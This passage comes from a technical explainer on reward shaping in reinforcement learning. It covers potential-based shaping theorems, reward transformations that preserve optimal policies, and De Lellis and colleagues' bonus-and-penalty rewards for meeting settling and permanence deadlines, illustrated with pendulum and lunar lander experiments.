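Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can go inside the maximum:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big(R(s,a,s')+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q^{*}(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big]\Big)$$

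This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q\* − Φ as the action values. Like the earlier one, it has only one solution, so Q\* − Φ must be the optimal action values for R + F. Adding F therefore lowers every action value in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and doesn't change which action is best.

Klassen notes that the identity holds for any policy π, so adding F lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s) whether or not π is optimal. Adding F therefore preserves the ranking of all policies from a given start state and the gaps in value between them. A policy whose value is 2 below the optimum under R is still 2 below it under R + F. This matters for learned policies, which are rarely optimal.

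The same thing is visible along a single trajectory. The potential added on arriving in a state cancels against the potential subtracted on leaving it, which leaves only the two ends:

$$F(s_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,s_2)+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T)=-\Phi(s_0)+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$$

For the pendulum with Φ = −θ² and γ = 0.99, the shaping reward gives no advantage to leaving the rod hanging. A rod that hangs motionless receives 0.01 × π² ≈ 0.099 of shaping reward at every step, for a discounted total of 9.87 over an infinite run. A controller that swings the rod up and balances it also receives 9.87, all of it during the swing.

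### What other added terms can do

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F is not a discounted potential difference, then there is at least one choice of transition probabilities and reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. F may still be harmless on the designer's own plant.

One can prove this by building a plant in which F changes the best policy. The plant has a resting state, where the controller stays forever and earns nothing. If F came from a potential Φ, the bonus for moving from a state s straight to the resting state would be −Φ(s), so these bonuses determine the only possible Φ. If F does not match that Φ, then for some states s₁ and s₂, going from s₁ to rest through s₂ earns a different total bonus from going there directly. Suppose the detour earns Δ more. If the controller can choose either route in s₁ and R gives a reward of Δ/2 for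 the direct one, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under R, but the detour is better by Δ/2 under R + F. For example, if F gives a bonus of 3 for moving from s₁ to s₂ and none elsewhere, Δ is 3 and R gives 1.5 for the direct route. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) uses the same construction to extend the theorem to potentials that depend on everything the learner has seen so far.

A term that is not potential-based may still leave the best policy unchanged on a particular plant. If the bonus in the three-state loop were 1 instead of 3, each lap would lose 1 overall, and the best policy would still be to head for the goal.

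The plant in the converse can be unrealistic. For example, a robot might jump across the room in one step. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that bounded potentials remain the only safe additions even when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. "Safe" here means safe for every reward and for every plant without the impossible transitions.

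Their work also gives a quick test for whether a bonus could change the best policy. All two-step routes with the same start and end must earn the same discounted bonus. A bonus of 1 for entering one grid cell fails, because a route through the cell earns it and a route around the cell does not.

### Changes that are safe on a known plant

Knowing the transition probabilities exactly does allow more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave the complete set of changes that keep the optimal policies of one given plant. A new reward R′ keeps them if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

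$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big)\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for exactly the actions that were optimal under R. Ψ is then the optimal value function of the new reward. The designer can pick any Ψ at all, pay the optimal actions just enough to reach equality, and pay the other actions anything less. The reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest is the case Ψ = 0. As with that reward, the recipe assumes that the designer already knows which actions are optimal.

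Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the best policy. Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action also leaves the best policy unchanged if the action's average reward stays the same, but that average depends on how likely each outcome is. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to a dry floor or a wet floor, a reward of 4 for dry and 0 for wet gives the same action values as a reward of 2 for either. On a plant where the floor is dry nine times in ten, the first version gives an average reward of 3.6, while the second still gives 2.

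Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same constant c to every reward is potential shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. This is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if runs never end, since otherwise a positive constant rewards the controller for prolonging them.

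| Change to the reward | Where the optimal policies stay the same | Ranking of the other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Every plant | Kept |
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Every plant | Kept |
| Add a constant to every reward | Every plant whose runs never end | Kept |
| Move reward between outcomes, same average | Plants on which the average stays the same | Kept |
| Any other change that satisfies the Ψ condition | The given plant | May change |

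Only the top three rows carry over from a simulator to the real machine without further checks.

### Why a potential cannot repair a faulty reward

The theorem also means that this kind of added reward cannot fix a bad optimal policy. Suppose a drone's return is 2 higher if it takes a short cut through a no-fly zone than if it goes around. The designer sets Φ = −100 inside the zone and 0 outside. With γ = 0.9, entering the zone adds −90 to the reward, and leaving on the next step adds 100, which is discounted to 90, so the total is zero. If the drone stays longer, each extra step inside adds 10 before discounting, and the total is still zero. The short cut's return therefore stays 2 higher whatever value the designer chooses for Φ inside the zone.

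The two pendulum controllers compared earlier are another case. The one that lets the rod slip at step 700 fails the requirement, but its return is more than 50 higher than that of the slow, acceptable one. Both start from the hanging position, so any given potential changes their returns by the same amount.

To change the best policy, the designer has to add a reward or penalty that later rewards don't cancel out, such as a penalty for entering the zone that is greater than 2 after discounting. De Lellis and colleagues' corrections for being in the goal region and for leaving it are examples. Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these corrections, so they need a separate proof that the new best policy is acceptable. The designer can then add any potential-based reward to speed up training without repeating that proof.

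Rewards that language models write often mix the two kinds of term. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes generated rewards that leave out the discount correction and include penalties for stagnation, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A bonus that the controller can collect at every step may make it delay finishing the task. Rewarding each milestone only once removes that incentive, but it can still change which of two trajectories is better.

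### Choosing the potential

Shaping with any potential Φ preserves the optimal policy, but some potentials make learning easier and others make it harder. Ng and colleagues suggest choosing Φ to approximate V\*, the optimal value function of the original reward. If Φ = V\*, every state has an optimal value of 0 under the shaped reward. The best action in each state then has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so a learner can recognise good actions by looking only one step ahead.

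Nobody who has to train a controller knows V\*, but a rough estimate may do. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random one otherwise. A controller heading for the goal therefore makes roughly 0.8 cells of progress per step, which suggests

$$\Phi_0(s)=-\frac{\text{number of cells to the goal}}{0.8}$$

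They trained with no shaping, with Φ₀ and with half of Φ₀. Both potentials sped up learning, although half of Φ₀ is a poor estimate of the value. In a harder version, the controller had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential for this version was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed for the whole task. It rises by t/5 with every subgoal and can be computed without knowing the best route between them.

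A control engineer can also build a potential from a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from rest, or from a ranked list of requirements.

For simple learning algorithms, shaping is exactly equivalent to changing the initial value estimates. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and, after each step, moves one entry part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates.

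For example, suppose a step from s to s′ has reward r = −1, with γ = 0.9, Φ(s) = 2 and Φ(s′) = 5. The shaped learner starts with zeros everywhere, so its error is −1 + (0.9 × 5 − 2) = 1.5. The other learner starts with 2 in s and 5 in s′, so its error is also −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 1.5. Because the errors are equal, the two tables still differ by Φ(s) in state s after the update, and the same argument applies to the next step. The learners also act alike if they choose actions by the differences between a state's entries, as they do when they take the best action, take it with occasional random exceptions, or use the softmax formula.

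If the learner stores its values in a table, the designer can use the potential to set the initial values instead of adding shaping rewards. A badly chosen potential therefore harms learning in the same way as bad initial values. Wiewiora recalls that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In deterministic plants, high initial estimates keep this time polynomial.

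Müller and Kudenko found that how well even the ideal potential, Φ = V\*, works depends on the starting values. On a 25 × 25 grid, Q-learning did not converge within 100,000 steps with starting values of 1 or −1. Starting from 0, it improved quickly but took much longer to settle, because untried actions had the same value as actions already found to be optimal. A shift of just 0.01 that gave optimal actions a higher value than untried ones solved the problem.

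Neural networks have no table of values to fill in, so Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential instead. The constant matters more than the theorem implies. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, a step that raises the potential by less than 0.505 gets a negative shaping reward, because discounting subtracts more than the progress adds. With a potential of −50, standing still earns 0.5. Adding a constant changes these thresholds but not how the states rank by potential.

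### The same optimum but different learning

In their main experiment, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared no shaping with two potentials, one based on straight-line distance and one based on the shortest path through the opening in the barrier, and held everything else fixed. The barrier was a wall in one task and lava in the other, where stepping into the lava ended the episode. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and the controller observed only a small square of the grid around itself. They ran each condition ten times and measured the average success rate over training.

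With a view of 7 × 7 cells, the controller scored 0.56 on the lava task without shaping, 0.84 with the shortest-path potential and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. The improvement from the shortest-path potential was only just statistically significant, but it was clearer with a 5 × 5 view. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference with either view. Without shaping, the controller's difficulty was finding the opening, and straight-line distance does not indicate where the opening is.

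The shortest-path potential also did harm in the wall task with the smaller view, where 3 of its 10 runs got stuck in loops and never learned, while all the unshaped runs succeeded. The reason is unknown. The potential was negative, so it gave a small reward for every step spent standing still, and in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. This seemed to explain the failures, but 2 of 10 runs still failed when Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized.

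### Episodes that end

The proof assumed that runs never end. If a run stops after T steps, the final term γ^TΦ(s_T) remains, and it depends on the end state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this term changes which end state the controller chooses. From a state with potential 0, one action ends the run in g₁, with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Another ends it in g₂, with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The controller should choose g₂. With shaping, g₁ is worth 1,000γ and g₂ is worth 100 + 10γ, so the controller prefers g₁ whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the values are 990 and 109.9.

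Grześ solves this problem by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the run stops. The last shaping reward then subtracts any potential the learner has built up, and the two end states are worth 0 and 100 again. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step does not help, because the same problem can arise one step earlier.

Grześ also applies this to runs that stop at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead leave the potential unchanged at the limit and bound the error. Their limit was 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential, or about 0.004% for the pendulum's 1,000 steps. The approximation is harmless there, but it would matter with a short run or a discount factor very close to 1.

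Setting terminal potentials to zero can encourage crashes early in training. If the potential is negative elsewhere, as distance-based ones usually are, shaping rewards a step into *any* terminal state as a sudden improvement, even if that step is a crash. Halfway to the goal, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's straight-line potential gave a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Lava was never the optimal choice, since an episode that ended there collected the same discounted shaping total as a successful one but missed the reward for reaching the goal. However, a learner has to discover this through training. Over the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. Such crashes only waste time in a simulator, but a designer who trains on a real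 machine would have to pay for the damage.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does so with guidance from a model that interprets images. A potential is a fairly safe place to use a fallible model, because a wrong one leaves the optimum where it was. The method relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko, who showed that the potential may change at every step if the bonus is

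$$F_k(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s)$$

where k counts the steps. Each state's potential then has the same value when the controller arrives as when it leaves.

Suppose the designer raises the potential of a state from 2 to 4 after the first step, with γ = 0.9. A controller that stays there forever earns 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 and then −0.4 at every later step, for a discounted total of −2. A controller that leaves at once for a state with potential 0 also earns −2. But if the designer calculates the first bonus using only the old potential, staying earns −0.2 and then −0.4 at every later step, for a discounted total of −3.8, so it looks 1.8 worse than leaving.

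This is easy to get wrong in algorithms that store old transitions and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways of updating the stored bonuses. Recomputing only the arrival potential means the potentials no longer cancel. Recomputing both potentials with the current Φ gives ordinary, valid shaping, although the learner faces a slightly different problem each time Φ changes. Bahrpeyma also warns that Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not by itself cover potentials that depend on the learner's hidden state, such as its current value estimates.

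### Potentials that depend on the action

Designers sometimes want to recommend actions as well as states, using a potential Φ(s, a). The same algebra then lowers each action value by Φ(s, a), which can change the order of the actions because Φ(s, a) differs between them. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 4, and the designer gives the better one a potential of 3 and the other 0. The shaped values are 2 and 4, so the controller picks the wrong action. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to the action values during training. This restores the values to 5 and 4 but requires changing the algorithm as well as the reward.

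In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any Markov reward into a potential of this type, so that adding the reward would not change the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. Their method instead shrinks the added reward to zero by the end of training.

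Another approach allows arbitrary bonuses, such as rewards for visiting unfamiliar states, and then offsets them. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every bonus before the episode ends. The amount subtracted has to grow with the delay. At γ = 0.9, offsetting a bonus of 2 seven steps later takes a deduction of 2/0.9⁷ ≈ 4.18. In 2025 Forbes and colleagues removed the need to subtract each bonus in full. Their newer method uses the learner's value estimates to adjust each bonus so that optimal actions remain equally good and other actions remain worse. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very hard to find, it kept the benefit of the exploration bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than training without a bonus. The guarantee holds only if training settles on stable policies.

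## Rewarding a controller for reaching a goal by a deadline and staying there

Potential-based terms don't change the ranking of policies, so a designer who wants the pendulum upright by step 500 needs a different kind of term. De Lellis and colleagues (*IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology*, 2024) add a bonus for every step that ends inside the goal region and a penalty for every step that leaves it. They choose the two amounts so that any trajectory with a return above a known threshold, σ, meets the requirement.

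### The requirement and the reward

The requirement consists of a goal region, a settling time k_s and a permanence time k_p. A trajectory is acceptable if it is in the goal region at some step up to k_s and doesn't leave the region at any step up to k_p. For the pendulum, k_s is 500 and k_p is 1,000.

Both clocks start at step 0, so the permanence time is not a length of stay. A controller that raises the rod at step 450 has to hold it for 550 steps. One that enters the region at step 60, slips out at step 70 and returns at step 90 has failed, even though it is back long before the deadline. (Swinging quickly through the upright position does not count as entering, because the region also limits the rod's speed to 0.42 radians per second.)

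The designer starts from any bounded base reward r_b, such as the standard pendulum reward, or zero. The reward for a step becomes

$$r=\begin{cases} r_b+b & \text{if the new state is in the goal region}\\ r_b-P & \text{if the step leaves the goal region}\\ r_b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where b is the bonus and P is the size of the exit penalty. The method needs only four numbers from the base reward. U_in and L_in are its highest and lowest values when the new state is inside the goal region, and U_out and L_out are the same for new states outside. For the pendulum, U_in = 0, L_in = −0.18, U_out = −0.018 and L_out = −16.27. The value of −0.018 belongs to a rod that is exactly upright but moving at 0.42 radians per second, which is the cheapest way to be outside.

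### Bounds from the three ways to fail

A trajectory can fail by never reaching the goal, reaching it late or leaving it early. For each case, De Lellis and colleagues work out the highest possible return and choose the constants so that it is at most σ.

A controller that never arrives earns at most U_out at every step, so the first condition is

$$\frac{U_{out}}{1-\gamma}\le\sigma$$

A controller that arrives late spends at least the first k_s steps outside. At best, it then earns U_in + b at every step for ever:

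$$\frac{U_{out}(1-\gamma^{k_s})+\gamma^{k_s}(U_{in}+b)}{1-\gamma}\le\sigma$$

Solving for b gives an upper limit on the bonus:

$$b\le\frac{\sigma(1-\gamma)-U_{out}(1-\gamma^{k_s})}{\gamma^{k_s}}-U_{in}$$

A controller that leaves early does best if it is inside at every step except step k_p. That is the last step at which leaving counts, so the penalty has its smallest weight there, γ^(k_p−1). The third condition is

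$$(U_{in}+b)\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{k_p-1}\right)+\gamma^{k_p-1}(U_{out}-P)\le\sigma$$

and it gives a lower limit on the penalty:

$$P\ge U_{out}+\frac{1}{\gamma^{k_p-1}}\left[(U_{in}+b)\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{k_p-1}\right)-\sigma\right]$$

If all three conditions hold, every trajectory with a return above σ is acceptable. The proof assumes that the plant is deterministic but does not use its equations of motion.

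### Discounting as a clock

The bonus for success is limited because the reward does not depend explicitly on time, so the deadline has to come from the discounting. A stream of bonuses that starts at step k is worth γ^(k−1)b/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 each step of delay reduces its value by 1%.

With σ = 10,000, the pendulum's bonus is 15,222. The bonuses then total about 1.52 million for a controller that is in the goal region from step 1, 688,000 for one that arrives at step 80, 10,103 for one that arrives at step 500, and 10,002 for one that arrives at step 501. The controller that arrives at step 501 also loses at least 1.75 while it is outside the region, so its highest possible return is exactly 10,000. With a larger bonus, the returns from some late arrivals would exceed σ.

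Because of this, the learner does not need the time as an input. The alternative is to include the time in the state. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* does this and ends the episode when time runs out.

### Choosing the constants

The limits also have to leave room for success. A trajectory that is in the goal region from the first step and stays for ever earns at least (L_in + b)/(1 − γ). This is more than σ if

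$$b>\sigma(1-\gamma)-L_{in}$$

This lower limit on the bonus is below the upper limit as long as

$$\sigma>\frac{U_{out}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{(U_{in}-L_{in})\,\gamma^{k_s}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{k_s})}$$

The procedure is then:

1. Find U_out, U_in and L_in for the base reward.
2. Choose σ above the bound just given.
3. Choose a bonus b between its lower and upper limits.
4. Choose an exit penalty P at or above its limit.
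5. Add the bonus and the penalty to the base reward, and train.

For the pendulum, γ^500 is 0.00657 and γ^999 is 0.0000436. Any σ above −1.64 would do, and De Lellis and colleagues choose 10,000. The bonus can then be anything from just over 100.18 up to

$$\frac{10{,}000\times0.01+0.018\times0.993}{0.00657}\approx15{,}222$$

They take the largest value. The exit penalty has to be at least

$$\frac{15{,}222\times100-10{,}000}{0.0000436}\approx34.7\text{ billion}$$

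and they use 35.0 billion.

The standard reward gave a higher return to a controller that raised the rod early but let it slip at step 700 than to an acceptable one that took until step 480 to raise it. The new reward reverses that order. The slip lowers the first controller's return by about 31 million after discounting, far more than the 1.52 million it could gain at most. The slower controller's return is at least 10,600, which exceeds σ.

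### How small can the numbers be?

Since huge rewards can make learning harder, De Lellis and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest bonus and penalty that the conditions allow. But if σ stays at 10,000 and only the bonus shrinks, a controller that reaches the goal and stays there can still fall short of σ. A bonus of 101 satisfies every condition and reduces the exit penalty to about 2.3 million. However, the bonuses are then worth at most 10,100 in total, and a controller that arrives at the second step gets at most 9,999. Only a trajectory that is in the goal region at the first step exceeds σ, and no controller can raise a hanging rod in one step.

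To avoid this, the designer can first choose a latest entry step k_z, by which a good controller should manage to arrive. Suppose a trajectory earns the worst possible base reward throughout, enters at step k_z and stays for ever. It clears σ if

$$\frac{L_{out}(1-\gamma^{k_z-1})+\gamma^{k_z-1}(L_{in}+b)}{1-\gamma}>\sigma$$

With the bonus of 15,222, this holds for every k_z up to 486. A trajectory that enters between steps 487 and 500 is acceptable, but its return may not exceed σ, depending on the rewards it collected before entering.

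A better way to shrink the numbers is to lower σ along with the bonus. The table applies the same formulas to other choices for the pendulum. In every row except the first, the bonus is the largest that σ allows.

| γ | σ | Bonus | Exit penalty | Latest entry that is sure to clear σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 101 | 2.3 million | Step 1 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 33 | 75 million | Step 109 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,525 | 3.5 billion | Step 406 |
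| 0.99 | 10,000 | 15,222 | 34.7 billion | Step 486 |
| 0.999 | 425,000 | 701 | 750,000 | Step 486 |

A designer who expects the rod to be up within 100 steps could use σ = 20, with a penalty more than 400 times smaller than the published one. The larger thresholds are needed only because the base reward can subtract up to 16.27 per step on the way up, and the bonus has to outweigh that even after a long delay. If the base reward is zero, a bonus of 1 and σ = 0.657 are enough to separate arrivals at step 500 from arrivals at step 501.

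Even then, the exit penalty has to be about 2.3 million times the bonus, because at γ = 0.99 an event at step 1,000 has a weight of only 1/22,900, and the penalty has to cancel a stream of bonuses worth about 100 times a single bonus. In the last row of the table, where γ = 0.999, the penalty is only about 1,070 times the bonus.

The higher discount factor also has drawbacks. Each sweep of the Bellman equation over all states is guaranteed to shrink the error in the values only by a factor of γ, so halving the error can take 69 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999, arriving one step late also lowers the discounted value of the bonuses by only 0.1%, so the values of a controller that arrives on time and one that arrives late are harder to tell apart.

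### The guarantee needs a policy that clears σ

These calculations do not show that a real controller can get a return above σ. If some policy does, the optimal policy is acceptable, because its return is at least as high. If no policy does, the theorem does not establish whether the optimal policy is acceptable. With the bonus of 101, for example, the optimal policy may well swing the rod up and hold it, but its return is below σ, as are the returns of failing policies.

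Whether a suitable policy exists depends on the plant, and De Lellis and colleagues leave general conditions for its existence to future work. They do give a quick test that rules out any deadline with fewer steps than the distance from the starting state to the goal region divided by the largest distance the state can move in one step. The hanging pendulum is about 2.7 from the goal region and can move about 1.1 per step, so the test rules out only deadlines of one or two steps. It does not account for the motor being too weak to lift the rod directly.

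A designer with a simulator can show that the requirement is achievable by finding one controller, however crude, whose return exceeds σ. For the pendulum, a hand-written rule that swings the rod back and forth, catches it upright by step 486 and keeps it there would be enough. Training may also produce such a controller, and a single test run would then show both that the requirement is achievable and that this controller meets it.

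### Comparing a learned value with σ

Q-learning and related methods estimate the return of the policy they are learning, so the designer can compare that estimate with σ. Let Q(x, u) be the learned value of action u in state x, and let J be the true return of the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q. De Lellis and colleagues prove that if the highest Q in a state is above σ, this policy is acceptable from that state, provided that the estimate and the true return are on the same side of σ. A sufficient condition for this is

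$$\Big|\max_u Q(x,u)-J\Big|<|J-\sigma|$$

The estimate can therefore be very inaccurate if the true return is far from σ. A pendulum policy that arrives at step 80 has a return of about 688,000, so an estimate that is 98% too low would still be above 10,000. With the constants for γ = 0.999, the same policy would have a return of about 646,000 and the threshold would be 425,000, so the estimate could be at most 34% too low.

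A false pass is the more serious risk. A policy that leaves the rod hanging has a return of −987, so overestimating that return by just under 11,000 would put the estimate above σ. That error is less than 1% of the 1.52 million a perfect controller could earn, and a tiny fraction of the exit penalty that the learner also has to fit.

The designer can't verify the accuracy condition from the learned values alone, because they don't know J. Q-learning with a table converges to the true optimal values under standard conditions, so the condition eventually holds, but the theorem gives no time by which it will. In a deterministic simulator, the designer can instead run the policy and compute its return. De Lellis and colleagues suggest pausing training at regular intervals for such a run, and stopping once the return exceeds σ. The run also shows directly whether the rod was up in time, so the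 value check is more useful for screening many starting states without a run from each, or for judging whether a controller can recover from a knock, since the deadline counts from whatever state the designer evaluates.

The check can also reject acceptable controllers. Suppose a controller raises the rod at step 80 and lets it slip at step 1,050, after the permanence time. It has met the requirement, but the slip lowers its discounted return by more than 900,000, to far below σ.

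### The pendulum and lander experiments

De Lellis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated plants. For the pendulum, they used Q-learning with a table of roughly 40,000 entries, so they divided the angle, speed and torque into bins, which were finer near upright, rest and zero torque. They trained the controller five times from scratch, and it took a random action 5% of the time to explore. According to the text, each session had 1,000 episodes, although the plotted returns run to 10,000. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

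All five learned policies swung the rod up and held it as required, but returns fell during training as the controller improved. This happened because, once the controller had learned to reach the goal region, its random exploratory actions sometimes knocked the rod out again, and the earlier it arrived, the earlier this could happen. An earlier exit lowers the return more because the penalty of 35 billion is discounted less, to 12.9 billion at step 100 compared with 4.7 billion at step 200.

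A designer who watched only the training returns would have concluded that learning was failing. De Lellis and colleagues note that reducing the exploration rate in later episodes avoids the problem, but that there is no general rule for how fast to reduce it. Test runs without random actions also avoid it, because they measure the policy the designer intends to use.

The second plant was *Lunar Lander*, in which a small spacecraft must come to rest upright on a landing pad. It has eight state variables and can fire one of three thrusters or none. The deadlines were again 500 and 1,000 steps. The base reward can reach 100 per step outside the goal region, so σ had to be above 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000, and De Lellis and colleagues chose 12,000. This gave a bonus of about 3,040 and an exit penalty of 6.93 billion. Their bounds guarantee a return above σ for any trajectory that lands by step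 268 and stays on the pad. The corresponding step for the pendulum was 486, much closer to the deadline.

For this plant they used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with neural networks and corrects for Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. All five sessions again produced policies that met the requirement, and this time the average training return rose above σ.

The lander experiment shows that a neural network can learn from the bonus, but it doesn't test whether the network can cope with the penalty for leaving the goal region. During training, the simulation stopped as soon as the craft had landed correctly, so the craft could not leave the region and the learner never received the penalty of 6.93 billion. The returns above 12,000 presumably count the bonus as continuing after the simulation stopped, since a single bonus is only 3,040. The pendulum experiment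 did include the penalty, but its learner stored values in a table, where a huge value in one entry does not directly disturb the others.

### Very large and rare rewards

Neural networks share their parameters across states, so a rare, enormous reward can distort estimates for every state. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a network learns values by minimising squared errors, larger rewards produce larger errors and gradients, which can dominate learning. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing*, blame this effect for problems in an earlier rocket controller with rewards in the hundreds per step. They say the gradients from value learning overwhelmed the shared update and stopped the policy from improving early in training.

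They kept rewards to around 1 per step, and their controller landed successfully in 99.98% of 100,000 test episodes, compared with 68.31% for the earlier controller. They also trained in stages and gave the controller different observations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward size. But if rewards in the hundreds cause problems, an exit penalty in the billions probably will too.

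Dividing every reward by the same number does not solve this, because the ratio between the penalty and the bonus stays the same. If the pendulum's exit penalty becomes 1, the bonus becomes 0.0000004.

Other forms of normalisation change the ratio, and with it the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) describes a power-grid controller whose penalties for line failures are orders of magnitude larger than its usual costs. During training, the method subtracts each episode's average reward from every reward in that episode and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a pendulum episode has 999 steps in the goal region and one exit. After normalisation, the exit counts as −31.6 and each of the other steps as 0.03. These numbers would be almost the same for a penalty of 35 million as for 35 billion, so the calculated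 size of P would have almost no effect on the rewards used in training. The power-grid study uses the original rewards for evaluation, and a designer who normalises this way could likewise compare a finished policy's original return with σ.

The opposite approach is to keep rewards small and tune them by hand. The quadrotor controller in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* earns at most 0.8 per step with its baseline reward. To get a faster response, the designers narrowed the broader of two bell curves in the horizontal position error by raising its coefficient from 0.5 to 4. They also raised the speed limit, above which an episode ends, from 0.8 to 1.0. For a slower, inspection-like response, they lowered the limit to 0.2, among other changes. Over 100 trials of each policy, the settling times changed as intended while the steady-state error stayed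 at about 2%.

*Reinforcement-learning-assisted control of four-roll mills* (2025), which steers a droplet in a flow, uses an in-goal bonus much like De Lellis and colleagues', but chooses its size by trial, keeping it fairly high because discounting will shrink it. Bonuses of 2 and 4 both brought the droplet within the target distance, and 4 needed slightly less training. A bonus of this size is much easier to learn from than a penalty in the billions but, like the quadrotor's reward, it does not certify that the controller meets a deadline.

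*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* comes closer to combining small numbers with a proof. It gives bounds on the weights of an arrival bonus, a guidance reward for getting closer and a penalty for collisions. The task is only to reach the goal, and the episode ends on arrival, so the reward needs no exit penalty. In a test with three agents that had to cover three landmarks within 25 steps, the arrival bonus was 10 and a collision weight of 12.5 satisfied the bounds. A guidance weight ten times the recommended one caused more failures to cover the landmarks, and so did a collision weight of 125, even though it also satisfied the bounds. Satisfying a bound by a wide margin can therefore make the learned policy worse without changing which policy is optimal.

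The same work handles sparse rewards by training in stages. Training starts without the collision constraint and then tightens it, so the agents can already reach the landmarks when the penalties begin. *NFQ2.0*'s remedy of adding one successful episode to the initial data would also suit De Lellis and colleagues' method, because the learner would receive the bonus early in training.

### Plants with randomness

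With random gusts, a learner maximises the average return over runs, which can exceed the threshold σ even when some runs fail the requirement. Suppose a controller raises the pendulum at step 80 on half of its runs and leaves it hanging on the rest. It fails half the time, but its average return is about 343,000, far above the threshold of 10,000.

The average does give some information about the probability of failure. Failing runs earn at most σ and no run earns more than M = (U_in + b)/(1 − γ), so

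$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\frac{M-\text{average return}}{M-\sigma}$$

For the pendulum, M is 1.52 million. Showing that at most 1% of runs fail would require an average of about 1.507 million, which a controller could reach only if it were in the goal region almost from the first step. The bonus rewards early arrival so strongly that a high average mostly reflects speed and is weak evidence of reliability.

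De Lellis and colleagues leave random dynamics to future work, and the bounds in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* also assume a plant without noise. Later methods for random plants mostly replace the return with a probability. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a probability of at least p of reaching a target without first entering a forbidden region. In states where some policy can meet this requirement, the controller minimises cost subject to it. In other states, it first tries to raise the probability.

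*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) learns such a probability directly as its value function. The value of a state is the chance of reaching the target before violating a constraint, so it lies between 0 and 1 and there are no large penalties to fit. The method assumes that the system eventually either reaches the target or violates a constraint. Both methods define success as reaching the target eventually, so a designer would have to add a clock to the state to impose a deadline, and another condition to make the controller stay at the target.

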